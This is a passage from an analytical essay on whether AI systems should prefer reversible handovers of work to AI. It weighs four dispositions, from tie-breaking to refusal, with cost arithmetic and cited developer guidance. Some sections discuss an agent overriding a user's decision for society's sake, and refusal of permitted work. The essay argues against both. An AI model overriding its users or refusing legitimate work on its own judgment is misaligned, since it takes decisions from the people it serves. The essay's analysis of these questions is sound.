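A consultant who exaggerates the value of reversibility misleads a few clients, and another consultant may err in the opposite direction. A model's errors do not average out, because it bases its advice to everyone on the same mistaken estimate. If people use it for ten million handovers a year and it always recommends a safeguard that costs 0.1, they gain 3 million in total when $q$ is 0.5 and lose 600,000 when $q$ is 0.05.

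The scale also makes it easier to correct the figure. A developer could give the preference to the model used by a random tenth of its business customers, then see what those customers spent on safeguards and whether they maintained them. If one handover in 125 involves a harm that people find and stop, 10,000 handovers would include about 80 such cases, enough to learn something from, provided that the harm appears during the trial. If the preference costs too much, the developer can retrain the model. The developer is therefore much better placed than a single user to make the forecast that the argument was supposed to avoid.

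Uniform advice can itself have structural effects. If the model recommends the same backup supplier to every insurer, that supplier won't be able to serve them all when they need it at the same time. The model would also advise each insurer separately, without access to the advice it had given the others. It could usefully warn the eighth insurer only if a regulator published how many firms were still training assessors.

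### Is the AI a proper party?

The case for giving AI systems this role is partly practical. A model may be helping to plan the handover at the stage when a way to reverse it is easiest to include, and no regulator will be present. The model may also have more information than the user about how similar handovers have gone.

Whether an AI system should favour reversible delegations depends largely on what it does when the user disagrees. Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to convert all claims files to a new supplier's format and delete the originals. Anthropic says that when a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should respect her wishes. OpenAI has a similar rule for users who want to build a skill but also ask for the work to be done. According to 日本時事新聞, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let the user choose, without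 giving her an unwanted lecture. Under either approach, the agent could mention that the deletion is permanent, offer to keep a copy and then do as the manager decides.

Leaving the decision to the user works well when the user bears the consequences. Anthropic describes the user's right to decide as covering matters within her own life and purview, which doesn't include the insurer's competitors. They lose an option, without being consulted, when the insurer stops training assessors. OpenAI requires permission for side effects that harm other people, but a user can now waive that rule, so the permission may come from someone who will not suffer the harm.

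If the agent overrides her for the sake of society, however, it takes on a political role. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose". A preference for reversible delegations is meant to leave future society free to choose, but it is not neutral, because it requires people today to pay to protect the arrangements they already have. An insurer that believes AI treats claimants more fairly than its assessors did will see the assessors' wages as a subsidy to a worse system. The agent can meet part of this objection by stating its preference openly, so that the insurer can dispute the preference or turn it off.

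The preference might also be missing from the models where it matters most. Anthropic wrote its constitution for general-access models and says some specialised models don't fully fit it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, published by the California Law Review, argues that the constitution does not govern the version of Claude deployed to the US Department of Defense. When the department demanded access to Claude for "all lawful purposes" in February 2026, the company refused, not the model. For handovers of public authority, laws and contracts are more dependable than a model's disposition, because courts can enforce them and the public can usually find out when they change.

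### Four forms the disposition could take

An AI system could use reversibility as a tie-breaker, tell people what will be hard to undo, give reversibility some weight against other benefits, or refuse to help with irreversible handovers.

| Disposition | What the AI system does | What it needs to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie-breaker | Chooses the reversible option when the others are no better | Which option is easier to undo | Seldom decides anything |
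| Disclosure | Tells the user what will be hard to undo, then follows her decision | What the user would lose the ability to do | Users may ignore it |
| Graded weight | Accepts some cost for reversibility | The size of $pqr(h-b)$ | Requires the missing forecasts |
| Refusal | Declines to help with an irreversible handover | Which handovers are bad enough to refuse | Loses the benefit, or sends the user elsewhere |

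An earlier edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) asked models to choose easily reversible approaches if all else was equal. This tie-breaker is easy to apply, and an outside evaluator can test it by offering a model pairs of plans that differ only in how easy they are to undo. It will often settle small choices, such as whether to archive a file or delete it. It would not have saved the jobs of the insurer's 37 extra assessors, because their wages made the two plans unequal.

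Disclosure covers those cases by leaving the comparison to the user. Its value depends on how often a warning changes her decision. Suppose that adding a way back reduces a plan's value by 0.1 but brings a benefit of 0.4, for a net gain of 0.3. If one user in twenty adds it after a warning, each warning is worth 0.015 on average. That makes a one-sentence warning worthwhile in a plan to replace 200 people, but not in every request for help with a spreadsheet. Users would also learn to skip warnings they saw repeatedly.

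Anthropic worries that a model trained to follow a narrow rule, such as always recommending professional help, could come to care more about avoiding blame than about the person it is helping. Training a model to always warn about irreversibility could have the same effect. A developer would do better to train it to mention only the two or three things that would be hardest to recover, and only when the handover is large.

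A graded weight would do the most good if it were set correctly. Suppose a developer sets it at 0.4 for every handover. Where a way back is worth only 0.04, the model will recommend a safeguard that costs 0.2, wasting 0.16. Where the stakes are much higher and a way back is worth 40, it will reject a safeguard that costs 1. The weight must therefore vary with the stakes and with the chance that people will notice a problem and act. A developer or regulator could supply estimates for familiar kinds of handover, such as moving customer records to a new supplier. For a new kind, the model would have to invent the figure, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was reasonable.

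In the illustration, a permanent handover has benefits of 10 and expected harm of 1.2, for a net value of 8.8. If the model refuses to help with it, some users will accept the revocable version and gain 0.3 each, but any who give up the handover will lose the full 8.8. Refusals therefore do more harm than good if more than about one user in thirty gives up. Others will ask a different model, which may not mention reversibility. Refusal can also cause irreversible losses, for instance when patients go without a service that the handover would have provided.

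The case for refusal is stronger when the handover would leave people unable to correct anything afterwards. If someone uses AI to take lasting control of a country's army and courts, other people may notice the harm at once but be unable to act, so $r$ is close to zero for that decision and many later ones. Anthropic thinks firm rules make the most sense when errors would do so much harm that predictability becomes critical, or when a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. An attempted seizure of power meets both conditions. Neither applies as clearly to a ministry that gives its benefit claims to an AI system without planning a way back. The ministry may be making a serious mistake, but a model can point that out and still help with the work.
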